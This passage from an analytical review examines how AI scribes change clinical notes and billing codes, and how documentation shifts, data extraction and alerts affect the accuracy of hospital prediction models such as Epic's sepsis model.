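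Much of that increase comes from longer text. In the sections with a hedging term before or after editing, the replaced wording grew from an average of 12.75 words to 19.80, so the number of hedging terms per 100 words fell slightly, from 5.5 to 5.3. The individual substitutions are better evidence of a shift towards uncertainty. The most common was from "likely" to "possibly" (71 cases), and the reverse was not among the ten most common. Drafts from one vendor needed a larger correction towards uncertainty than drafts from the other. Still, about 90 percent of the sections had no hedging-related replacement.

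*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the same health system that help explain these edits. One clinician described saying "possibly this" and finding a definite diagnosis in the draft. Others found that the software had split one condition into several diagnoses, or had listed an old diagnosis as a current problem because someone mentioned it during the visit. If a clinician misses such an error, a model that extracts diagnoses from notes will count an illness that the patient doesn't have.

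Some edits had a financial or legal purpose. Clinicians added details to justify the visit level, and wrote "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling it out, to protect themselves in case they were wrong. One clinician recorded the severity of patients' illnesses so that the hospital's expected mortality would be "appropriate". Notes drafted by a scribe therefore still reflect the older incentives, because clinicians put back the wording that payment and ratings depend on.

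### Omissions and invented findings

Unedited drafts contain many errors. Kuhn cites one study in which 70 percent of drafts had at least one error, and another in which the products omitted or got wrong an average of 26.3 percent of key clinical elements. In a simulated test of five products, about three quarters of the errors were omissions. These figures don't measure the error rate in signed notes, but omissions are hard to correct because nothing in the draft shows that something is missing.

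Clinicians in the Irvine interviews often had to add symptoms that the patient had denied. Suppose a physician asks a patient with stomach pain about black stools (melena), a sign of internal bleeding, and the patient says no. A typed note might include "denies melena", which records the patient's answer and shows that the physician considered bleeding. A text model loses both pieces of information if the AI draft leaves the phrase out. One clinician reported that a draft had turned a question into a symptom, an error that would give the model a false warning.

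Scribes can also add false findings to notes. *One note in three* (2026) tested three commercial products on the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some written for the test. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes for telephone consultations, where no examination was possible. The notes came from test runs, so no clinician had corrected them. The lead investigator works for the company Composo. A model that uses examination findings would treat these invented entries as real observations.

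Errors may also be more common for some groups of patients. Wolfe and Welsh cite a 2020 comparison of five speech-recognition systems by Koenecke and colleagues, in which the average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The comparison did not test complete scribes, and current rates may be very different. But if a scribe omits more of one group's symptoms, a model that treats an unmentioned symptom as absent will underestimate risk more for that group.

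### More psychiatric symptoms, fewer recorded interventions

In a study of annual check-ups, notes by AI scribes recorded more psychiatric symptoms, but fewer patients received a diagnosis or treatment. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro et al., 2026) examined 20,302 notes written between February 2023 and February 2025 in the Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's systems. Castro and colleagues matched four equal groups of visits on patients' social and clinical characteristics: those with an AI scribe, those with a human scribe, those without a scribe in the same period, and those from before AI scribes were in use.

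The AI group had 5,076 notes, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* (2026). All the patients had completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression form, and 5 percent scored in the moderate or more severe range. The average patient was 48 years old, and 59 percent of the visits were by women.

Castro and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to estimate symptom levels in each note across six domains, including positive and negative feelings, cognition and social functioning. The AI-scribed notes had significantly higher levels in all six. They also checked whether the patient had any of three interventions: a new diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a mental-health referral. According to Psychiatric News, 14 percent did with an AI scribe and 17 percent did with a human scribe or none.

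After statistical adjustment, the odds of an intervention were 0.83 times as high at AI-scribed visits as at unscribed visits in the same period (95 percent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). The ratio for human-scribed visits was 0.97 (0.85 to 1.11), so human scribing was not associated with the same decline. Castro and colleagues suggest that automation may make clinicians less active in general, just as autopilot can make pilots less proficient.

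The results don't establish that explanation. Clinicians who adopt AI scribes may treat depression differently, or may choose to use the scribe at visits where depression is not the main concern. Matching cannot remove differences that the medical record doesn't contain. The symptom scores may also be biased, because one language model graded text that another had drafted, and it may have scored full, explicit sentences higher than a physician's shorthand. The combined outcome doesn't show whether diagnoses, prescriptions or referrals fell most.

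Whatever the cause, the relation between the text and the outcome label changed. Suppose a developer trains a text model on notes written without AI scribes to predict the combined outcome, which 17 percent of patients have. Of 1,000 notes, 200 mention low mood, and 60 percent of those patients have the outcome, compared with 6.25 percent of the other 800. With AI scribes, 300 of 1,000 notes mention low mood, and the share of patients with the outcome falls to 14 percent. The 17 and 14 percent come from the study, and the other figures are hypothetical.

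| Per 1,000 annual visits | Unscribed notes | Only the text changes | Text and label both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that mention low mood | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Outcomes the old model predicts | 170 | 224 | 224 |
| Outcomes in the record | 170 | 170 | 140 |
| Predicted / recorded | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.60 |

The text and the label change in opposite directions, so their effects on calibration add up. The model may still rank patients almost as well as before. For example, if 110 of the 140 patients with the outcome have low mood in their notes, the AUROC falls only from 0.80 to 0.78.

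Refitting the model to scribed visits would correct the average prediction but might make the model less useful. It would predict a risk of 37 percent instead of 60 percent for patients whose notes mention low mood. If these patients are as depressed as before and clinicians now treat fewer of them, the new model would reproduce that lower rate of treatment. A clinic looking for untreated depression would do better to use the PHQ-9 score as the label, because the patient fills in the form and the scribe doesn't affect it.

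### Work units, visits and visit levels

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied billing at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) from January 2023 to April 2025. Of 1,565 physicians, 698 adopted one of two scribes. The study's main measure was the relative value unit (RVU), which Medicare uses to weight services for payment.

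Holmgren and colleagues used a difference-in-differences analysis:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before).

Subtracting the change among the other physicians removes trends that affect everyone, such as new payment rules. After this adjustment, adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week (95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75) and had 0.80 more visits (0.05 to 1.56). RVUs per visit rose by 0.04, and insurers did not deny a larger share of claims. At 2025 Medicare rates, the extra RVUs were worth about $3,044 per physician a year.

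According to a UCSF summary, RVUs rose 5.8 percent and visits rose 2.8 percent. That implies about 31 RVUs and 29 visits a week before adoption, or roughly 1.1 RVUs per visit. The 0.80 extra visits would then account for about 0.9 of the 1.81 extra RVUs, and higher billing per visit would account for the rest. This split is imprecise because the estimate for visits is very uncertain.

Higher billing per visit could reflect more services, such as minor procedures, as well as higher visit levels. The analysis adjusted for visit length and the Charlson index, a score based on a patient's other illnesses over the previous year, but that score depends on recorded diagnoses. Holmgren and colleagues leave open whether the increase reflects more care, more accurate coding or upcoding. The stable denial rate doesn't show which explanation is right, because an insurer can accept a claim without checking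 how ill the patient was.

A larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026), found a smaller relative increase in visits. It compared 1,809 adopters with 6,772 other clinicians at five academic health systems. After adjustment, adopters had 0.49 more visits a week (95 percent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.81). Unadjusted weekly visits fell in both groups, by 1.47 among adopters and 1.83 among the others, so the relative increase reflects a smaller decline among adopters. UCSF was one of the five systems, so the two studies are not independent.

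Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that adopting an AI scribe brought in $167 more per clinician each month from visit codes. Clinicians had about two additional visits a month, so the increase comes to $79 per additional visit, about the price of an ordinary office visit. The extra visits could therefore explain the revenue without any move to higher visit levels. The revenue estimate took visit levels into account, but the study's main outcomes were time and the number of visits.

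Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* calculated the share of visits coded at levels 4 and 5 in 2018 and 2024. It used insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced the use of AI scribes.

| Health system | Established patients, 2018 to 2024 | New patients, 2018 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% to 67.2% | 51.3% to 64.8% |
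| B | 40.9% to 52.7% | 42.9% to 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% to 72.9% | 60.5% to 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% to 60.2% | 44.5% to 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% to 64.6% | 47.5% to 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% to 57.7% | 43.7% to 60.2% |

These increases are large, but the period includes the 2021 visit-coding reform, and Trilliant Health doesn't describe a comparison group or report when each system adopted scribes. As a rough benchmark, its earlier analysis found that the share of physician office visits nationally with code 99214 alone rose from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45.0 percent in 2023, before most clinicians had a scribe. Much of the rise at the six systems would probably have happened without scribes.

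Trilliant Health also compared 2021 with 2024, which avoids the start of the reform. The share of established patients' visits at the higher levels rose in every diagnosis group, by between 1.9 percentage points for ear diseases and 16.3 for a category that includes routine check-ups. Clinicians were still adapting to the new rule in those years, so this comparison cannot isolate the scribes' effect. Trilliant Health argues that the rise probably reflects fuller documentation rather than fraud. That is plausible, but claims data alone cannot show whether the notes or the patients' conditions justified the codes.

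### Four ways a scribed record can differ

A higher visit level or a longer list of symptoms after adoption of an AI scribe can have at least four causes, only three of which are documentation shifts.

| Cause | Hypothetical example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients | The physician uses the scribe mainly for simple visits | Questionnaires or laboratory results that don't depend on the note |
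| More said aloud | The physician says "no swelling in the ankles" for the microphone | Recordings of visits with and without a scribe |
| More recorded | The patient always mentioned poor sleep, but only the scribe includes it | The recording compared with the signed note |
| More billed | A coder gives a note with the same content a higher level | Coders who grade old and new notes without knowing which is which |

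The extra visits can explain only a little, because at UCSF they made up less than 3 percent of an adopter's weekly visits. Even if they all differed from the rest, they would shift the share of patients with any given characteristic by less than 3 percentage points. The choice of which visits to record matters more, especially in emergency departments. The American Hospital Association attributes 19 percent of the growth in hospital expenses between 2019 and 2024 to sicker, more complex patients. A general trend toward sicker patients could contribute to Trilliant Health's results, but it could not easily explain a difference between adopters and their colleagues in the same weeks.

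Speech is the least studied of the four. Kuhn advises clinicians to state important findings clearly during the visit. A physician who follows this advice may produce a fuller note without examining the patient any differently. But saying findings aloud could also prompt the patient to mention another symptom, changing both the conversation and the information available for care.

Li and colleagues' comparison of each clinician's notes supports the third cause, although the longer histories in those notes could also reflect longer conversations. The rise in RVUs per visit at UCSF is suggestive evidence for the fourth. None of these results separates what was said from what was documented and what was billed, which would require recordings of the visits. GAO notes that some products don't store recordings or transcripts, so outsiders may be unable to check what patients and clinicians said.

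Randomized trials can rule out the possibility that enthusiastic adopters account for the results. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which 238 outpatient physicians were assigned to DAX, a competing scribe called Nabla, or no scribe. According to Wolfe and Welsh, physicians with Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time in their notes than those without a scribe, while DAX made no significant difference. These findings concern physicians' effort and don't show whether the content of the notes changed.

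Wolfe and Welsh also summarize a trial by Afshar and colleagues, in which 66 practitioners started using Abridge at randomly assigned times over 24 weeks. The trial covered more than 71,000 notes, and compliance with billing rules for diagnosis codes improved significantly. This is stronger evidence that a scribe can affect coding than the cohort studies provide. But better compliance doesn't necessarily mean more diagnoses, since a note can also comply by supporting the same code more clearly.

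### Different products and later versions

Results from one scribe may not hold for another. Scribes from different vendors differed in histories, hedging and time savings, and *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* also found notable differences in performance among six products in Canada. Omissions were a persistent problem. Changing vendors may therefore expose a hospital's text models to a second documentation shift, even if every clinician already uses a scribe.

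An update from the same vendor can have a similar effect. The vendor may replace the speech-recognition software or the language model, or revise the instructions that determine a note's format. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) lists product changes during deployment among the normal features of scribes. An update can change every user's drafts on the same day, whereas the effect of physicians changing their own writing habits may build up over months.

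In the earlier word-count example, one extra mention of "chest pain" raised a patient's predicted odds of a heart attack about elevenfold. Suppose a hospital refits this model after adopting a scribe that omits denied symptoms. The vendor then releases an update that adds "denies chest pain" to the notes of patients without it. Their predicted risks jump, although their symptoms have not changed. The hospital refits the model again, but a later version of the scribe drops the phrase to shorten the notes, and the predictions become too low. A language model that handles "denies" correctly may be less sensitive to these changes in wording, but an update that changes which symptoms reach the note could still make its predictions less accurate.

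Scribe updates may also aim to change the codes. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and coding, reports that vendors who once advertised time savings increasingly promote higher revenue. It cites Ambience Healthcare, which in July 2025 described its product as a system for coding as well as documentation. An update that prompts clinicians for billable details could change both the note text and the outcome label.

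Hospitals could trace such changes if they stored the vendor, version number and unedited draft with each note. At Irvine, the record system's audit trail kept both the drafts and the final text, which made the editing studies possible. Hospitals could also test an update the same way as a template revision. With patients' consent, they would run both versions of the scribe on the same recordings and apply their fixed prediction model to the two sets of drafts. Clinicians' edits might later remove part of any difference.

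### Evidence from models that use the notes

No published study appears to have tested a fixed clinical text model on notes from before and after clinicians adopted AI scribes, though hospitals may have run such tests without publishing them. Togunwa and Platt wrote in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (August 2026) that few studies examine how AI-mediated documentation alters predictive models or other later uses of the data. They recommend monitoring for drift, and warn that AI errors may be harder to notice than human errors because they are more uniform from note to note. Ekstrom reviewed six evaluations of scribes in use and found that none systematically compared how well AI and human notes preserved the patient's story.

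The closest experiment is the one by Liu and colleagues described earlier, which concerns summaries rather than risk predictions. Adding AI-written text did slight harm with all seven language models they tested. To find out why, they also had an AI rephrase the copied human notes used for comparison, without changing their content. The rephrased notes did no measurable harm, so the harm came from the content of the AI-written text rather than its style.

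If risk models behave the same way, the smoother sentences in scribed histories may matter less than omitted denials of symptoms and added diagnoses. In another part of the experiment, roughly 3 to 31 percent of unsupported diagnoses carried over into later summaries, depending on the model and the type of diagnosis. However, the added text was chart summaries, not notes drafted from recorded visits. A risk model with fixed word weights may also be far more sensitive to style than a large language model.

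As with the trial of overnight checks, researchers could use the completed scribe trials to test a fixed risk model by comparing its predictions with outcomes the scribe doesn't write, such as deaths, laboratory results or questionnaires. The larger trial had only about 80 physicians in each group, so the groups' patients could still differ by chance. Comparing each physician's notes from before and during the trial would reduce that problem.

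## Follow-up studies of deployed models

Hospitals that run a prediction model on current patients can store its scores, and researchers can later compare them with the patients' outcomes. Much of this research concerns a sepsis model released in 2018 by Epic, a maker of electronic health record software. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

### The first Epic sepsis model

The first version is a logistic regression that rescores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is proprietary, but its known inputs include antibiotics. An antibiotic order is a strong care-process signal because clinicians usually give these drugs only once they suspect an infection. The outcome label came from billing codes, so clinicians' and coders' decisions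 influenced both the model's inputs and its label.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of them, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. Physician's Weekly (2021) reports that the model produced alerts for 18 percent of hospitalized patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. Per 1,000 hospitalizations, that means about 180 patients had alerts, of whom about 23 had sepsis, and about 47 others had sepsis but no alert.

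Clinicians also learned little from most of the correct alerts. Only 7 percent of the sepsis cases, or about 5 per 1,000 hospitalizations, involved a patient whom the model identified and who had not received timely antibiotics.

### Predictions made before clinicians acted

The 2021 validation counted scores from before the onset of sepsis, but clinicians often begin testing and treatment before a patient meets the criteria. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore used earlier cutoffs. They examined 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, 4.9 percent of them with sepsis. They took orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate as signs that a clinician had recognized the illness. For each hospitalization, they used the highest score before the cutoff.

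| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 | – | 8% |
| Before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids) | 0.55 | – | – |
| Before an order for blood cultures | 0.53 | – | 6% |
| Before the first test order (lactate or cultures) | 0.49 | – | – |
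| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the strictest cutoff, the model ranked patients no better than chance, and its alerts were correct about as often as random picks would have been.

A hypothetical patient shows how the same scores can produce such different results. Her score is 3 at 1 p.m., when a physician orders a lactate test. It reaches 9 at 2 p.m., after she starts antibiotics, and 30 that night. She meets the sepsis criteria at 2:15 p.m. At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the model detects her sepsis if researchers count every score up to discharge or up to 2:15, but misses it if they stop at the lactate order.

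In 85 percent of the hospitalizations with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. SEP-1 may contribute to this, because it rewards early testing and treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model can therefore predict sepsis before the patient meets that definition, but hours after a clinician would have started treatment.

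Part of the fall in AUROC has other causes. Earlier cutoffs leave less information of every kind. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders before the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 before they met the criteria. Using each patient's highest score also lowers the AUROC at early cutoffs. A patient with sepsis may have only a few scores before the first order, while a patient who never receives any of the four orders has scores from the whole stay and so has more chances of a high one. This may help explain an AUROC below 0.5.

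Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without clinicians' current orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for predictions made before any of the four orders. The AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison model's drop of 0.09 is the effect of less data and shorter windows, the other 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop comes from its greater dependence on clinicians' actions. This division is rough because the two models differ in more than their use of orders.

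The strictest cutoff may also exclude some useful warnings. Lactate was the first of the four orders in 47 percent of hospitalizations with sepsis, and 38 percent of lactate orders came from order sets. A physician who places a standard bundle of orders may not yet suspect sepsis, so a warning afterward could still help. An Epic spokesperson raised a different objection, telling Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model improved patient outcomes. A model with a poor AUROC could improve outcomes if its alerts led staff to check patients more carefully, but better outcomes would not show that the model recognized sepsis before clinicians did.

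### The claim that data drift caused the Michigan result

Togunwa and Platt attribute the model's low sensitivity and frequent false alarms at Michigan to "data drift and documentation variability", citing the 2021 validation. That study doesn't establish either cause. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), it covered one hospital from December 2018 to October 2019, so it didn't compare earlier records with later ones or different ways of recording similar patients.

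In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers also attributed the disagreement with Epic to differences in how the two groups defined the onset and timing of sepsis. He called Epic's definition, which was based on billing codes alone, imprecise. The later cutoff analysis by Kamran and colleagues supports the importance of timing. For the same hospital, patients and years, they obtained AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.47 depending on which scores they counted.

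Drift could still have contributed to the model's poor performance at Michigan. Epic's training data ended in 2015, the year SEP-1 began, and lactate testing became more common at US hospitals afterwards. The training hospitals also did not include Michigan, where practices may always have been different. The 2021 result does not show how much each difference contributed, or whether the model would have done better at Michigan in 2015.

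### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many decision trees instead of a single logistic formula, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using it. More than 100 organizations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. The study defined sepsis by Sepsis-3 and repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order.

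| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians' orders | Alerts correct when the model finds 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at the earlier cutoff, so the second version evidently depends much less on these orders than the first did. The researchers also ran the first version on the same encounters, and its AUROC before the sepsis criteria ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the second version did improve on the first for these patients. But comparing the 0.47 in the earlier study with the 0.80 here would exaggerate the improvement, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and included different patients.

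The second version still depends on one part of the care process, how quickly the laboratory reports a blood count. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour without one, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before their count was reported. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, a threshold that finds 60 percent of the remaining cases finds only about 42 percent of all cases. A hospital with slower blood counts would have more patients without a usable score, even if its patients were no sicker.

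Results also depend on what researchers count as a prediction. The AUROCs in the table use one result per encounter. When Wong and colleagues instead tested whether sepsis followed each score within four hours, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.86, and staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case.

The choice of sepsis definition and cutoff time affects other evaluations too. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, using only predictions made before orders for cultures and intravenous antibiotics slightly lowered the AUROC for SEP-1's definition of sepsis but not for Sepsis-3. Using only predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the Sepsis-3 AUROC to 0.75.

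Each of the four health systems adjusted the second version to its own records before using it, and the study began immediately afterwards. The results therefore show how well a newly adjusted model worked, but not how long it would keep working if ordering or documentation habits changed.

### Separating the effects of time and data extraction

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, did try to divide a loss in performance among its causes, for a different model at Michigan. The model predicts which patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, during a hospital stay. They trained it on 175,934 hospital encounters from 2013 to 2017 and ran it daily on new patients from July 2020 to June 2021. Clinicians never saw the scores, so the model could not influence treatment.

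The training data came from a research database that received entries between a day and a week after staff made them. Live predictions needed fresher data, which separate programs collected in under eight hours. A drop in performance could therefore come from the passage of time or from differences between the two data sources. To separate these two causes, Ötles and colleagues later extracted the same 2020–2021 encounters again from the research database and ran the same fixed model on them.

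| Data | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–2021, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–2021, live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ in time but not in how the data were extracted, and the last two differ in extraction but not in time. The total loss in AUROC is the sum of the two differences:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767), or 0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016.

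On these figures, the extraction method accounts for the whole loss, and the model would have done slightly better in the second year if the live data had matched the database. Differences between patients can't have caused the 0.016, because both versions of the data describe the same patients on the same days. But the total loss is too small to distinguish from zero (95 percent confidence interval −0.033 to 0.056), and only 188 of the 26,864 live encounters involved the infection.

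By contrast, most of the 0.026 worsening in the Brier score came with the passage of time (0.023), and only 0.003 came from the extraction. This is weaker evidence about calibration than it seems. Only 0.7 percent of patients caught the infection, so predicting 0.7 percent for everyone would have scored about 0.007. The model's scores were far too high to be realistic probabilities in either year, partly because the calculation used each patient's highest daily score.

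Ötles and colleagues then used data from July to December 2020 to test the effect of replacing live inputs with values from the database, one group at a time. Replacing the medication history raised the AUROC the most, from 0.769 to 0.787. Replacing current medications raised it to 0.774 and replacing ward locations raised it to 0.772, while replacing laboratory results or vital signs lowered it slightly.

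Some of these differences came from the software, which processed location codes in two ways. Others came from staff revising the record. Physicians often cancel or change drug orders, for example, and the database holds the later version. The team therefore switched from drug orders to records of the drugs nurses gave, which change less after entry.

This experiment isolates an effect of data handling, but it doesn't separate any change in documentation habits between the two years from changes in patients and treatment. The time component includes all of these.

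### Calibration over ten years

Longer studies allow more time to detect calibration drift, but it is just as hard to tell how much each cause contributed. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which Davis and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict acute kidney injury in patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed near 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

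Over the same period, the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent. A model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7 percent would have overestimated the risk by 24 percent at the end. The patients also became older, more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, and clinicians used various drugs more often. These observations suggest that patients and treatment changed, but they don't show how much each contributed, and recording may have changed too. Doctors usually diagnose acute kidney injury from a rise in creatinine, so fewer recorded cases could mean fewer injuries or fewer repeat tests.

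EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, drifted further. In 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent, while actual mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. The ratio of predicted to actual deaths therefore increased from about 1.4 to 2.7.

*Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* attributes this drift to changing demographics. That can't be the whole explanation, because older or sicker patients should have raised actual deaths as well as predicted ones. If the inputs had stayed the same, the average prediction would have remained at 5.6 percent, twice the final death rate. The fall in mortality therefore accounts for a twofold overprediction, and better care probably explains much of that fall. The rise in predictions from 5.6 to 7.6 percent came from the inputs.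 Patients may have been sicker, their illnesses may have been recorded more fully, or both, and the published averages are not enough to tell which.

### Changes in alerts during the pandemic

Covid changed patients and hospital routines at the same time. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the first Epic model produced very different numbers of alerts for patients with and without covid, although its AUROC was similar in the two groups. This could happen if, for example, covid added five points to every infected patient's score. Infected patients would keep the same ranking among themselves, but many more of them would cross the alert threshold. The Michigan hospital that switched off its sepsis alert in April 2020 faced this kind of problem.

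The number of alerts also depends on which patients are in the hospital. Suppose a hospital has 60 patients in for planned operations, 5 percent of whom have an alert, and 40 emergency patients, 30 percent of whom have one. That makes 15 alerts among 100 patients. If the hospital cancels 50 of the operations and admits 20 covid patients, 40 percent of whom have an alert, it will have about 20 alerts among 70 patients. The share of patients with an alert almost doubles, from 15 to 29 percent, although the emergency patients' scores haven't changed.

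During the pandemic, the Michigan hospital opened new covid units, and its existing units had fewer patients. Ötles and colleagues found significant changes in recorded locations and types of admission. Their infection model used ward location as an input, and a new location code could mean that the patient had covid, that the ward had different infection-control rules, or just that the hospital had reorganized its beds. Because all three changed together, comparing scores from before and during the pandemic can't isolate the effect of documentation.

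### Alerts that change a model's later data

A model can also change the records it later uses. After a sepsis alert, a physician may order a culture, start antibiotics and write "sepsis considered" in the note. If the model uses antibiotics as an input, the patient's next score rises partly because of the first alert. A colleague who sees the higher score may take it as new evidence that the patient is getting worse.

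When alerts prompt clinicians to prescribe antibiotics, an antibiotic order can also become a weaker sign of sepsis over time, just as a test order becomes a weaker sign of illness when the test is mandated. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* similarly argues that T-MACS, a model for patients with suspected heart attacks, may lose accuracy because using it changes both the patients and the relation between inputs and outcomes.

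Alerts can also improve a model's measured performance without improving its predictions. As Wong and colleagues applied it in 2026, Sepsis-3 requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics as well as signs of organ failure, so patients with untreated sepsis are not labelled as having it. In a hypothetical hospital, 60 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 200 patients, including 36 of the 60.

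| | Clinicians ignore the alerts | Clinicians treat every patient with sepsis and an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases among patients with an alert | 27 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Labelled cases among patients without an alert | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Measured share of sepsis cases with an alert | 60% | 67% |
| Measured share of alerts that are correct | 13.5% | 18% |

The model's scores are the same in both columns, and it identifies the same 36 patients. An alert can instead lower the model's measured performance when treatment works very well. If early antibiotics prevent organ failure, the patient never meets the definition, and the correct alert counts as a false alarm.

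Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the second Epic model's measured accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the model was introduced, which is evidence against a large new effect on labels. But the first version had already been producing alerts at all four health systems, so the comparison doesn't show what the records would have looked like without alerts. The hospitals could not test both versions silently because they relied on the alerts for care.

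### Monitoring reports and documentation changes

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organization. The study excluded systems that developers had retrained or given new alert thresholds, so changes to the models can't explain the results. It compared performance before deployment with performance in the first six months of use and in the period after that.

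Calibration worsened in all four systems, often before any detectable change in how well they ranked patients. The decline in calibration was more strongly associated with missing inputs, delayed data and other signs of workflow than with patients' characteristics or how common the outcome was. Missing inputs and delays also gave earlier warning than outcomes, which took time to enter the record.

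These results support monitoring the flow of data, but they don't identify a documentation change as the cause of the decline. A missing laboratory value could mean that a form changed, a data connection failed, or patients were healthier and needed fewer tests. The study also used the number of predictions as a sign of workflow, but that number can rise just because more patients arrive. The four systems are anonymous, so outside researchers cannot match the timing of the decline to a new template or rule.

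Evidence that a documentation change made a model less accurate would be stronger if the change happened on a known date and on only some wards. For example, a hospital might make a required nursing entry on confusion optional on some wards in March. In April, a model that uses the entry might start to underpredict deaths on those wards but not on others where patients are equally ill.

The hospital could then ask nurses on the changed wards to complete the old entry for a random sample of patients, and run the same model with and without that entry. If the old entry restores calibration, its loss caused the error. Hospitals need to know what data the model received for each prediction to run this kind of test. Ötles and colleagues recommend databases that preserve every earlier state of the record, because later corrections can otherwise hide the entries that produced a wrong score.

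## Experiments on reducing dependence on care-process signals

Developers can use existing records to test how much a model depends on care-process signals before they deploy it. If it depends on them too much, they can change the model's inputs or training, or plan to update the model when documentation habits change.

### Tests before deployment

One test is to train a second model on care-process signals alone and compare its performance with the full model's. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did this with hospital charges. They found that even demographics and other information known at admission, without any charges, captured most of the predictive signal in the full-record benchmark. They argue that a new model should outperform charges alone before its developers claim that it can guide clinicians, and that the improvement should come from data that clinicians' actions don't already reveal,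 such as raw images or continuous monitoring. Similar performance doesn't prove that the full model ignores physiology, because orders and measurements can carry the same information.

The opposite test is to remove the care-process inputs and retrain the model. If performance hardly falls, the model does not need them. But copies of the signal may remain, for instance in the placeholder values for missing results. Blanking the inputs of a trained model without retraining is less informative because the model may fail for unrelated reasons, as probably happened in the *PatientWM* experiment.

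Developers can also evaluate a model using only the predictions it makes before clinicians act. This restriction lowered the AUROC of the first Epic sepsis model from 0.62 to 0.47.

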